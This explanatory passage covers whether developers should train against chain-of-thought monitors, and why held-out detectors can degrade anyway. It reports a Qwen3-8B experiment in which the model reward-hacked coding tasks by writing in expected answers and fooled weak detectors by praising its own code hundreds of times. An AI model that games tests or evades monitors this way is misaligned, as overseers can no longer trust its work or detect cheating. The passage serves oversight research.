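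Developers face this choice with a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this text as a private space where training does not punish a model for what it thinks. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the ability to monitor it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on signals from such monitoring, but accepts that this partly rewards models for hiding misbehaviour. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* would not rule out training on any signal in advance, as long as developers keep validation signals that are uncorrelated with the training signals.

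Keeping a signal separate from training is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally letting training affect its models' chains of thought, and warns that such accidents can make safety evaluations badly misleading.

A reserved signal can also get worse even when nobody trains on it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post about work at Aether Research, describes experiments with Qwen3-8B on coding tasks that it could pass by writing in the expected answer. Training penalised the model when one detector flagged suspected cheating, while the researchers tracked several others that were not used in training. Some detectors were language models that read the output, and others were probes that checked a fixed model's internal activity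 for signs of cheating as it processed the same text.

Training against a probe made the language-model detectors worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against a weak language model did the same to the probes. Strong language models degraded less and were hard to evade. In one run, the model learned to praise its own code hundreds of times. This fooled the weak detectors but made the strong ones more likely to flag even honest solutions as cheating. The experiments used one model, one type of task and few runs, so they show that separate signals can fail together but not how often this happens.

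Some detectors gave cheating lower suspicion scores than before, but still scored it higher than honest work. A developer could restore these detectors by choosing a new threshold, which requires some trusted labels. The detectors that failed usually declined gradually, so checking them several times during training could catch the problem. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the reserved signal improves is optimising for that signal too.
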